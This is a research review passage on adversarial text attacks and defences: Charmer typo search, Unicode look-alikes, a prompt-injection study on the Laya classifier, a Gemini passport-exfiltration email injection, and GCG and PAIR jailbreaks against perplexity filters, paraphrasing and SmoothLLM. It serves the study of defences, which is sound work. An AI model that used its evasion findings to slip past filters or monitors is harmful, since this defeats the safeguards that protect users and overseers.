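In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences with a stronger attack called Charmer. It first makes a trial change at every position to find the 20 where an edit does the most harm. It then tries every available character and deletions at those positions, and keeps the most damaging result. It repeats this process up to ten times. Against undefended BERT, Charmer succeeded on every film review that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits.

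They then checked how much each defence depended on five limits that earlier tests had placed on the attacker. The table gives Charmer's success rate when they removed one limit and kept the other four.

| Limit removed | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| No second edit in the same word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No edits to words under four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
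| No change to the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| No change to the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The word recogniser did poorly even with every limit on the attack in place. Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two edits, with replacement letters only from neighbouring keys, whereas Charmer could make more edits and use any letter.

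The results for robust encodings follow closely from what the guarantee covers. Jones and colleagues had already allowed typos in short words, so dropping the limit on short words changed nothing. They had not allowed a new first letter, so "food" is not on their list of typos for "good". The largest jump came from allowing characters other than lowercase letters. A digit or punctuation mark inside a word usually produces a string that isn't on the list for any word. The string is then replaced with the "unknown" symbol, so the attacker can probably erase almost any word from BERT's input. Charmer didn't need rare symbols for this, because it used only characters that already occurred in the dataset.

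The limits come from research on reading, which found that people cope well with jumbled letters inside a word if the ends stay fixed. One objection to removing them is that some edits, such as turning "good" into "food", might mislead a human too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a single word can lose its meaning as long as the sentence keeps its own. They measured this with an automatic similarity score, which is weaker evidence than human judgement. Against the word recogniser, removing all five limits raised the score from 0.85 to 0.90, since the attack then needed only 1.28 edits instead of 2.08. The objection hardly applies to inserted spaces, since anyone can read "go od".

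A defender could add more typos to the list. But if the list included changes to first letters, "good" would share typos with "food", "mood" and "wood", and the groups would have to grow or the codes would become less stable. Inserted spaces are even harder to handle, because the method encodes one word at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider training on Charmer's own attacks more promising.

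### Correctly spelled synonyms

Neither defence works against a change from "good" to "fine". The recogniser's task is to output the word that the writer typed or meant to type, so even a perfect recogniser would pass "fine", or any other synonym, to the classifier unchanged.

Robust encodings fail for a different reason. All the listed typos keep a word's first and last letters, so only words with the same first and last letters can share a group. "Good" and "fine" therefore always have different codes, and BERT receives a different input for each.

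Jones and colleagues note that their framework extends easily to synonyms, by grouping words by meaning instead of spelling. This would require a new set of codes with its own drawbacks, including the risk of grouping opposites together, a problem Jia and colleagues encountered.

### Models that read characters

Another approach is to have the model read characters, so that a typo can't break a word into unfamiliar tokens. The evidence on whether this helps seems to conflict. Pruthi and colleagues compared small recurrent networks on the film reviews and found that those reading characters were more vulnerable than those reading whole words. One edit lowered the word model's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and the character model's from 70.3% to 32.6%. BERT, which reads word pieces, lost about as much as the character model.

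They again attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can give the model. A whole-word model turns most misspellings of "beautiful" into the same unknown symbol, whereas a character model receives a different input for each one. When the same recogniser passed on unknown words, sensitivity was 11.3% for whole-word classifiers and 30.3% for those that read characters or word pieces.

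Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks* (*Information*, 2026). They trained eight detectors of malicious prompts, then tested them on text with either a space between every two characters or look-alikes in place of Latin letters. The scores below are each detector's performance on the altered text divided by its performance on the original, so 1.00 means no loss.

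| Detector | Look-alike letters | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, recurrent | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Characters, convolutional | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Words, recurrent (both types) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Words, convolutional | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Words, residual | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Words, transformer | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The paper recommends the recurrent character model, but the two recurrent word models have the same scores. On these two attacks, the network's design mattered at least as much as whether it read characters or words. The word models also did surprisingly well on spaced-out text, which should contain almost no words they know. If only the malicious prompts had been altered, a detector that flagged anything unreadable would get a high score.

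A separate set of heavily disguised prompts gives stronger evidence for the character model, which caught 54.7% of them, compared with 17% to 23% for the word models. But the best word model did better on prompts that expressed malicious intent through complex wording, catching 94.7% compared with 61.2% for the character model.

The two studies used different kinds of attack, which might explain why their results conflict. Pruthi and colleagues searched through every permitted edit for one that worked, while Kushnerov and colleagues applied the same change to every prompt. Having many distinct inputs is a weakness only if an attacker can try them. Character models seem to handle random typos better than word-piece models. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same additional training and then corrupted 10% of the characters in their input. CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70% of its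 performance, while three word-piece models kept 49% to 55%. When the input was missing words instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

An older result suggests that search is not the whole explanation. *Char2Subword* (2020) added a character-based component to a multilingual version of BERT and attacked it with DeepWordBug, which finds the most influential words and misspells them. The modified model lost 12.4 points of accuracy and the original lost 16.8, so building words from characters helped even against a targeted attack. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe DeepWordBug's misspellings as random typos. The attack therefore makes little use of the extra options that a character model offers, and is a much weaker test than trying every edit.

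The choice of comparison also matters. Pruthi and colleagues found that character-level models did worse than whole-word models and about as well as word-piece models. CANINE's advantage was over word-piece models, so it doesn't contradict the result for whole words. The use of search to choose edits probably explains part of the conflict, but we can't tell how much from this evidence, because Pruthi and colleagues tested their classifiers only on edits found by search and Kushnerov and colleagues tested theirs only on fixed edits.

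### Language models that read bytes

Most recent work on this question concerns language models that read bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store text. Robustness to noisy spelling was an early reason for building them, according to *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024). In *ByT5* (2021), random capital letters lowered a token-based model's scores by 25.7 and 14.3 points on two measures, but lowered its byte-based counterpart's by only 1.5 and 0.2. Altıntaş and colleagues later found that English spelling errors reduced ByT5's performance by only 4%.

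Newer designs show similar advantages. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that combines bytes into words internally. When the whole prompt was in capitals, a token-based model lost three times as much accuracy as this one did.

Extra training doesn't always remove the difference between token and byte models. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a Llama model from tokens to bytes, then trained both versions on distorted text. On text with spaces between the letters, the token version stayed at 46.59% after ten rounds of training, while the byte version rose from 48.78% to 56.07%. But the byte version's final robustness score, averaged over all the distortions, was only about one point higher.

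The advantage also depends on the level of the change. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), altered spacing and indentation in programming problems barely affected the score of a byte-based model with seven billion parameters but sharply reduced that of a token-based one. When the researchers rewrote the syntax of the code instead, every model did much worse.

Byte models have drawbacks that help explain why tokens remain standard. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that they consistently learn less efficiently and do worse on ordinary tasks than token models. A new byte-level design also doesn't necessarily add much robustness. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) compares several designs on a multiple-choice test with five character distortions. The best design averaged 29.00% accuracy and a plain transformer averaged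 27.73%, while random guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

All these tests of byte models used fixed or random distortions. They provide considerable evidence about how the models handle typos and careless formatting, but they don't show whether a byte model would withstand an attacker who searches as Charmer does.

### Unicode normalisation

A more direct defence against look-alike letters and invisible characters is to convert them back before the model reads the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes normalisation rules that turn a decorative Gothic "T" into an ordinary one. But these rules don't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because the two are different letters that look the same. As *Stringalign* (2026) explains, Unicode has a separate list of such pairs, and a defence has to apply a list of this kind as an additional step.

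Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeBERTa-ConPara* on a detector of AI-generated text, where the attacker wants machine-written text to pass as human. Their cleaning step replaces look-alike characters, deletes invisible ones, removes accents and reduces repeated spaces to one. They applied it to the training data, the test text, both or neither, and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

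| Training data | Text under test | Look-alikes detected | Invisible characters detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The last figure equals the detector's result on unattacked text, so cleaning at the time of use completely removed the effect of both attacks. Cleaning the training data, however, did harm. It turned many of the attacked texts in that data into exact copies of the originals, and the researchers discarded these copies as duplicates. The detector therefore lost examples from which it could have learned to handle such attacks.

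Cleaning also helped with only two of the twelve kinds of text that Mady and colleagues tested. For the other ten, including paraphrases, it made almost no difference to how much an attack hurt detection. It can't repair "go od" either, because it reduces repeated spaces to one but doesn't remove a single misplaced space. All the tests were in English, and the same replacements could damage Russian or Greek text, where the look-alikes are the correct letters.

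## Training, detection and text cleaning tested across levels

The spelling defences described above work at only one level. Bouri and Saoud describe this as normal in the field, where researchers use spell checkers against character-level attacks and other methods against word substitutions. Adversarial training and detection are not inherently limited to one level. A model trained on misspelled reviews might become less sensitive to small changes in general, and a detector might find a sign of tampering common to all attacks. Researchers can test this by building a defence using attacks at one level and testing it against attacks at another.

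### Adversarial training with typos or synonyms

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran this test with BERT on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews. They trained some models on character edits chosen by Charmer, with one edit per review, and others on word substitutions from an attack called TextGrad. Both groups used TRADES, a training objective that rewards a model for labelling the original review correctly and for giving almost the same output on the attacked copy. They then tested both groups against Charmer, again with one edit, and against TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that neither group had trained on.

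| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of character attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| On character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| On word substitutions | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits cut the success of character attacks by about two thirds but did not protect against word substitutions. Training on word substitutions gave some protection against other word substitutions, but none against a single changed character.

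Abad Rocamora and colleagues go further and conclude that word-level training damages character-level robustness. The rise in attack success rate from 64.02% to 67.34% is weak evidence for this, because they report a spread of 4.87 points over five training runs. But success rates count only the reviews that a model classified correctly before the attack, so they don't reflect the loss of clean accuracy. After one adversarial character edit, the standard model still classified about 33% of all reviews correctly, compared with 69% for the character-trained models and 26% for the word-trained ones.

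The tokeniser probably explains much of the failure to transfer. A character-level change can split "good" into the tokens "go" and "od", whereas a word-level change might replace it with the intact word "fine", so training on one gives a model no practice with the other.

It doesn't explain why training on word substitutions lowered clean accuracy so much more. The likely reason is that such substitutions often change a review's meaning, as TextGrad's did in more than half of its attacks. When they do, TRADES trains the model to give the same output for two reviews that mean different things, which works against learning the task. The training curves fit this account. With TextGrad, accuracy on clean and misspelled reviews rose for about 400 steps and then fell, while accuracy under word attack kept rising. With Charmer, accuracy on clean and misspelled reviews rose throughout.

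The word-trained models faced a harder test than the character-trained ones. The character-trained models were tested against the same attack program used to train them, which could make only one edit. The word-trained models were tested against a new attack that could change much more text, since TextFooler's changes to undefended BERT came to about 17 characters per review. So the gap between 20% and 71% doesn't mean that character attacks are that much easier to defend against. There is stronger evidence that training at one level doesn't transfer to the other.

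Transfer can also fail within the character level. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained spam detectors on attacked text messages, leaving some kinds of attack out of the training data. The attacks were misplaced spaces, deleted, swapped and inserted letters, invisible characters, and look-alikes from other alphabets. Robustness carried over almost completely to unseen attacks of the same class, but much less to attacks on the character encoding, such as look-alike letters. Training on typos teaches a model about misspelled Latin words, but a word containing a Cyrillic letter can produce quite different tokens.

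These attacks are practical, since the invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact on both Android and iPhone when Salman and colleagues sent altered messages between real phones. A control character that reverses the order of displayed text did not survive. The study took the attacked messages it used for training from the test set, which may make the trained detectors look better than they are. This overlap would not obviously explain the gap between typos and look-alikes.

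### Detectors on word, character and sentence attacks

A detector has a simpler task than a robust classifier, because it only has to notice that someone has altered the text. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, built a detector on the idea that attackers concentrate on the words that matter most to the classifier. They measure this with saliency, the rate at which the score $F_y$ for the predicted label changes as the vector $w_i$ of a word changes:

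$$r_i=\frac{\partial F_y(X)}{\partial w_i}$$

TextShield computes saliency in four ways and passes each set of values to a small recurrent network. A final layer combines the four outputs. If the result is "adversarial", a corrector replaces the highest-saliency words with their most frequent synonyms, and the classifier runs again on the corrected text.

Shen and colleagues report the detector's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

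$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If half the texts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 67%, so that is the baseline for judging a detector's score.

| Dataset | Four word-level attacks | Look-alike characters | Two sentence-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 89.9% to 95.1% | 84.9% | 76.9% and 80.9% |
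| IMDB | 91.8% to 96.6% | 84.9% | 80.3% and 81.4% |
| Yelp | 91.0% to 97.5% | 85.1% | 80.1% and 80.4% |

Sentence-level attacks rework a whole sentence and come closest to the prompt level. Shen and colleagues suggest that they are harder to detect because the changes are more complicated and affect meaning at a higher level. A more specific reason is that the detector looks for individual words with suspicious saliency, and a replacement sentence may not contain any.

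Training probably contributed as well. In the word-level tests, Shen and colleagues trained the detector on three word-level attacks and tested it on a different one. They say only that the character and sentence tests were similar, so the detector may not have been trained on any attacks at those levels.

Results also vary widely between attacks at the same level. Placing TextShield in front of BERT raised the model's accuracy on AG-News under TextFooler from 45.5% to 89.5%. Under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the context, accuracy rose from 9.6% to only 63.0%, even though the detector had trained on examples of that attack.

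A newer detector found character attacks the easiest. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, hide the 20 most important words of a text one at a time and measure how far the model's internal representation moves. If $e$ is the representation of the full text and $e_k$ the representation with word $k$ hidden, the sensitivity to that word is

$$s_k=1-\frac{e\cdot e_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e_k\rVert}$$

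A value of zero means the two representations point in the same direction. The average was 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for attacked ones. A small recurrent network then classifies each text from the pattern of sensitivity and importance across its words.

Averaged over three datasets and two models, GPS correctly classified 92.9% of texts against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, 89.4% against TextFooler and 83.2% against BERT-Attack. No level is therefore hardest for every detector. Tuck and Verma also rebuilt TextShield from its published description, because no official code was available. It correctly classified 81.3% and 77.5% of misspelled IMDB reviews for the two models, less than GPS did when it hid words at random.

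They then trained GPS on one attack and tested it on another:

| Attack in training | Attack in test | F1 on the training attack | F1 on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | BERT-Attack (words) | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | TextFooler (words) | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| BERT-Attack (words) | DeepWordBug (characters) | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| TextFooler (words) | DeepWordBug (characters) | 0.904 | 0.915 |

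A detector trained on typos scored lower against BERT-Attack than flagging every input would, while a detector trained on BERT-Attack lost no performance on typos. Tuck and Verma's explanation is that DeepWordBug, which produced the typos, is the weakest of the three attacks, and that training on a strong attack prepares a detector for a weak one better than the reverse.

Another of their results suggests that word substitutions and typos leave different signals. GPS detected word substitutions better when the words it ranked as important were the ones the attacker had changed. The rank correlation between detection performance and this overlap was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which is indistinguishable from zero. Typos seem to disturb the representation of the whole text, so it hardly matters which words GPS hides. A detector trained only on this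 broad disturbance can miss a fluent substitute that affects a few words. The disturbance might also explain why detection transferred from words to characters when adversarial training did not, since a detector can use any trace of an attack but a classifier has to recover the right answer.

A method that doesn't learn the appearance of an attack can treat the two levels more evenly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, hide each of the $n$ words in turn and have a language model fill the gap with its $k$ best guesses. The suspicion score is the share of these rebuilt texts on which the classifier changes its label:

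$$S=\frac{\text{rebuilt texts with a different label}}{n\times k}$$

An ordinary text usually keeps its label when one word changes, so its score is near zero. In an attacked text, the language model is likely to replace the damaging misspelling or unusual synonym with a more ordinary word. For BERT on AG-News, the F1 scores were 0.961 and 0.985 on two word-substitution attacks and 0.950 and 0.940 on two attacks that change characters. A faster version, which tests only the 30% of words that most influence the classifier, did about as well.

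An older detector called FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. Zhang and colleagues did not score it on character attacks because a misspelled word often has no synonym to look up. Shen and colleagues tested it on look-alike characters, where its F1 was 70% to 78%, not far above the F1 from flagging every input.

None of these tests used adaptive attacks, so in one respect they are easier than real use. Tuck and Verma also excluded every failed attack, so their results don't show how often GPS would flag harmless text with typos.

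### The Laya study

The experiments above mostly compare typos with synonyms. Khan and P, who work at Intel, added whole sentences to the comparison in *Antares-Smaug* (November 2026), and tested training, cleaning and detection on the same model. The model, Laya, makes decisions for other software. It receives a text, a question and a list of named options with short descriptions, and returns a probability for each option. For example, it might decide where to send a customer's complaint without anyone reading the message.

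If the customer writes a sentence telling the model which option to choose, the attack is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the model is supposed to process as data. Injected sentences resemble prompt-level attacks because they are fluent, but they don't fully meet the audit's definition of a semantic jailbreak because deleting the added sentence would usually undo the attack.

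Khan and P applied 81 different edits to each of 566 short texts. They sorted the edits into families and allowed the defences to draw on only four of them:

| Role | Families | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the defences | Commands, leaked labels, character noise, neutral filler text | 18 |
| Withheld | New commands, imitation model output, false claims of approval, other Unicode edits, disguised commands, floods of text, edited option descriptions, decoy options | 49 |
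| Controls | Parts of an injection tested separately, such as an option's name alone | 14 |

An attack counted as successful if it changed an answer that was right on the unedited text. For sentence attacks, the new answer also had to be the one the attacker chose. Most of the results below are for a version of Laya that Khan and P fine-tuned on 2,818 examples, 109 of which already contained injections. This version classified 87.1% of the unedited texts correctly.

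The absolute rates may not carry over to real messages. A language model wrote all the texts and supplied the correct labels, although a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the files the texts came from. The attacks were written by hand, usually five or fewer per family, and every version of Laya builds on the same underlying network. Khan and P expect the ranking of attacks and the contrast between defences to carry over better than the percentages.

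### How sentences and characters do their damage

Without further defences, new commands, imitation model output and false claims of approval each made the model choose the attacker's option on 36% to 38% of texts. The controls showed that these sentences depend on naming an option. A command that named no option succeeded on 2.0% of texts and an option's name alone on 7.1%, compared with 37.1% for the best of the original commands. The publicly released Laya responded more crudely, choosing an option on 31.9% of texts even when the sentence stated that the option was definitely wrong, as if it were matching words and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

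Character edits don't mention any of the answer options, so they can make the model wrong but can't steer it to a particular answer. They were still the most damaging attacks in the study. The fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible space was added after every character, and 57% when every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike was replaced with it.

Khan and P tested 16 character edits and found that the model generally lost more answers when an edit split the text into more tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 means that both measures rank the edits in the same order. How the edit looked to a human mattered much less. With a control character that reverses the displayed text, the model lost only 2.6% of answers, because the tokens stay almost unchanged.

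This agrees with the earlier finding by Tao and colleagues that character noise alters far more tokens than losing whole words does. But a correlation can't show that the extra tokens cause all the damage, because an edit that adds many tokens usually changes many characters too. Laya also accepts only 512 tokens and places the text last, so a text that grows several times longer may lose its ending.

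### Training with some attacks withheld

To test adversarial training, Khan and P started again from the released model and trained it on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 copies of existing examples with attacks added. They gave a control model the same number of extra copies without attacks, so any difference came from the attacks and not from more training.

Training on all four available families cut the success rate of the three unseen kinds of sentence attack from 33.4% to 3.4%. The success rate for unseen Unicode edits and unseen filler text together fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%, and most of that drop came from the filler text. The first row gives the control model's success rates, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

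| Attacks added in training | Unseen sentence attacks | Unseen Unicode edits | Unseen filler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 34.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Commands | −30.0 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Leaked labels | −29.1 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Character noise | −4.5 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Neutral filler | −15.8 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| All four | −30.0 | −3.0 | −7.4 |

(The control figures belong to the comparison with the command-trained model and differ slightly in the other rows.)

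Among sentence-level attacks, training on commands alone protected the model from imitation output and false claims of approval just as well as training on everything did. This contradicted Khan and P's prediction that training on one family of attacks would help little against others. These attacks all add text that names an option, so the model could apparently learn to discount such text whatever its wording.

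Training gave no comparable protection against character edits. Training on character noise reduced the success of character-edit attacks by only 5.8 points and made the model more vulnerable to filler text. Some of the smaller changes in the table may be random variation, since two training runs of the same recipe differed by 1.1 points on average and each adversarial model was trained only once.

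This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Charmer experiment, where training on character edits cut the success rate of such edits from 64% to 20%, because the methods had little in common. Charmer searched for the most damaging edit to each training example, and the test allowed a single edit. Khan and P added a few hundred examples with fixed kinds of noise, then tested edits that could alter every character. Their result shows that training on a small amount of ordinary noise prepares a model poorly for heavy Unicode edits, but not that training can't protect a model from character attacks.

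### Frozen and informed text cleaners

Khan and P also wrote two programs that clean the text before Laya processes it. They based one of them, the frozen cleaner, only on the four available attack families. It removes invisible zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words with the Latin letters, and deletes sentences that contain typical injection phrases. They recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any results on the withheld attacks, to show that they didn't adjust it afterwards.

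They also wrote the informed cleaner before seeing results, but knowing the full list of attack families. It normalises Unicode, removes all invisible formatting characters, and converts Greek as well as Cyrillic look-alikes. It also deletes any sentence that combines an option's name with a claim about the answer. The table shows attack success on the fine-tuned model.

| Attacks | No cleaner | Frozen cleaner | Informed cleaner |
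|---|---|---|---|
| Available commands and leaked labels | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Available character noise and filler | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| Withheld sentence attacks | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Withheld Unicode edits | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Disguised commands | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Withheld floods and filler | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen cleaner was built from commands and leaked labels. It cut the success of those attacks by 72%, but cut the success of new sentence attacks by only 27%. A developer who tested it only on the attacks it was built from would have greatly overestimated how well it worked. Neither cleaner reduced average accuracy on unedited texts.

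The difference between the two cleaners comes largely from which attacks they were written to stop. Knowing about Unicode edits was almost enough to stop them, because a program can list the invisible characters and common look-alikes and remove them. Knowing about sentence attacks helped much less, because an attacker can word a sentence in countless ways. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the new sentence attacks but barely affected the Unicode edits.

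Khan and P acknowledge that the 1.5% result is the best case for rules of this kind rather than a test against unexpected attacks. Similarly, Mady and colleagues' detector of AI-generated text recovered fully when their cleaning step covered the characters used in the attack.

A third way to prepare the input was to rename the options "A", "B", "C" and so on, so that names in the text wouldn't match any option. This lowered the success rate of withheld sentence attacks from 36.8% to 26.0%. It didn't help against Unicode edits, and it raised the success rate of decoy options and edited descriptions from 6.1% to 15.5%, perhaps because the model lost the information in the real names.

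### A check that deletes option names

Since sentence attacks depend on naming an option, a defender can delete every option name from the text and see how much the answer shifts. A large shift suggests that the name was steering the model. Khan and P measured how well this separates successful attacks from the same texts without an attack. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text has a higher suspicion score $s$ than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

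$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{attacked}}>s_{\text{clean}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attacked}}=s_{\text{clean}})$$

A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Warning sign | Withheld sentence attacks and similar | Withheld Unicode edits and filler |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shifts when option names are deleted | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Answer changes when options are reordered | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Low confidence in the answer | 0.69 | 0.84 |

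The check detected injected sentences very well but did no better than chance on Unicode edits and filler text, which contain no option name to delete. Low confidence was a better sign of those changes, presumably because scrambled text gives the model little evidence for any answer. An injected sentence does give it apparent evidence, and when a new command succeeded, the fine-tuned model's median confidence in the attacker's option was 97%. Sending low-confidence cases for human review would therefore have missed most of these attacks.

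How a check performs in use depends on the level of suspicion chosen to trigger an alarm, as well as on its AUROC. Khan and P set this level so that 5% of clean texts would cause a false alarm. On texts with unfamiliar options or in other languages, the name check raised false alarms on 8% of clean texts and caught 67% of successful withheld attacks. The reordering check raised false alarms on 18% of the clean texts.

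An attacker who knew about the name check could also try to avoid it by pasting an option's description into the text without its name. Such descriptions still got the option chosen for 16.6% of texts. Khan and P didn't test the check against such an attacker.

### The best of 34 strings

The success rates so far are averages over fixed attacks, but an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. Khan and P estimated the effect by choosing, for each text, the most successful of 34 withheld attacks that aim at a particular option.

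| Version of Laya | One attack, on average | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| With the frozen cleaner | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| With the informed cleaner | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Trained on the four families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |

The frozen cleaner gave almost no protection from this attacker. The trained model looked nearly safe against an average attack, yet at least one of the 34 worked on most texts. A low average doesn't prevent this, because different attacks succeed on different texts. If each attack had an independent 5.3% chance on every text, the chance that at least one would work is

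$$1-(1-0.053)^{34}\approx 84\%$$

The actual figure was lower, at 57.9%, because the attacks tended to succeed on the same texts. Even so, letting the attacker choose from all 34 attacks changed the ranking of the defences. The trained model failed less than half as often as the informed cleaner against a single attack, but slightly more often when the attacker could choose.

This attacker needs to see Laya's output to pick an attack that works, and the sender of a complaint usually can't see it. On the other hand, the 34 attacks were all written in advance. Khan and P ran no attack that searched for new wording or optimised a string against the model, and such an attack could succeed more often than any selection from a fixed list.

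## Defences around language models against optimised strings and fluent requests

Unlike a classifier, which has to label a changed text correctly, a chat model has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it, whatever form the attacker gives it. Most of the defences in this section date from 2023 and 2024, when the best-known attack was GCG, which adds an unreadable suffix to a request. These defences worked very well against such suffixes. Their results against fluent requests have been much less consistent, and an audit from August 2026 found almost no benefit.

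### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt that a reference language model predicts too poorly. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a four-token prompt a probability of one in a hundred. The perplexity is then 100. If one of the four is a stray fragment with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to

$$\left(100^3\times 10^6\right)^{1/4}=1000$$

In a prompt of 40 tokens, the same fragment would raise the perplexity only from 100 to about 126, so a long ordinary text can hide a short strange one. For this reason Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tested a version that checks the text in stretches of ten tokens. It rejects the prompt if any stretch $W$ exceeds a threshold $T$:

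$$-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})>T$$

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set, so that it would block only requests with a suffix. At most 1% of the requests with GCG suffixes got past either version of the filter. The two versions also rejected 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, which Jain and colleagues consider too many for a filter used on its own.

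A high perplexity shows that a text is unusual, not that it is harmful. Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences scored by GPT-2, an early language model:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Pratap and colleagues give 1,000 as roughly the best threshold for catching GCG strings, but that threshold would reject the harmless typo and accept the text with the reversed meaning.

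An attacker can also search for a suffix that is both effective and easy to predict, though this was difficult in 2023. When Jain and colleagues pushed the search towards low perplexity as far as they could without ruining the attack, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the version that checks short stretches of text. They warned that better search methods might change this, and Chen and colleagues' stronger attack later did, at least for the filter placed in front of Llama 3.

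In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on Google's Gemini models in which a malicious email tells the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker. One attack, Beam Search, adds a suffix of random-looking tokens. Two others, Actor Critic and TAP, produce readable text. A perplexity filter set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless emails caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks. The attacker's goal and the target model were the same in each comparison, so this is fairly direct evidence that the filter works against changes at only one level.

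### Paraphrasing

Another early defence uses a second language model to paraphrase the prompt before the chat model receives it. Paraphrasing is meant to remove the suffix while preserving the request. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase prompts and measured how often three older chat models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With GCG suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Plain request |
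|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complies with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt, passing on its refusal instead. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco.

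Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing works much better against some fluent attacks than others. On the two Gemini 1.5 models, paraphrasing the email cut the success rate of Actor Critic from about 98% to 1% or less, but reduced that of TAP only from 82–88% to 36–40%. An automated search can apparently produce a fluent attack that depends on its exact wording almost as much as a string of gibberish does. The result also depends on the model, since paraphrasing was only marginally successful on Gemini 2.0.

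### SmoothLLM and the results on PAIR

SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over the model's responses to copies of the prompt with random typos, worked best against GCG, the attack it was designed for. Robey and colleagues report that it cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The success rates of two other attacks that use optimised strings also fell to near zero. The main drawback was lower accuracy on ordinary questions. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A later variant uses the altered copies only for the vote and answers the original prompt, which avoided the loss on a test of following instructions.

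PAIR, which uses one language model to write fluent jailbreaks for another, was harder to stop. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by an average of 60% in relative terms, and a perplexity filter reduced it by 32%. SmoothLLM's effect varied widely, from halving PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4 to cutting it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

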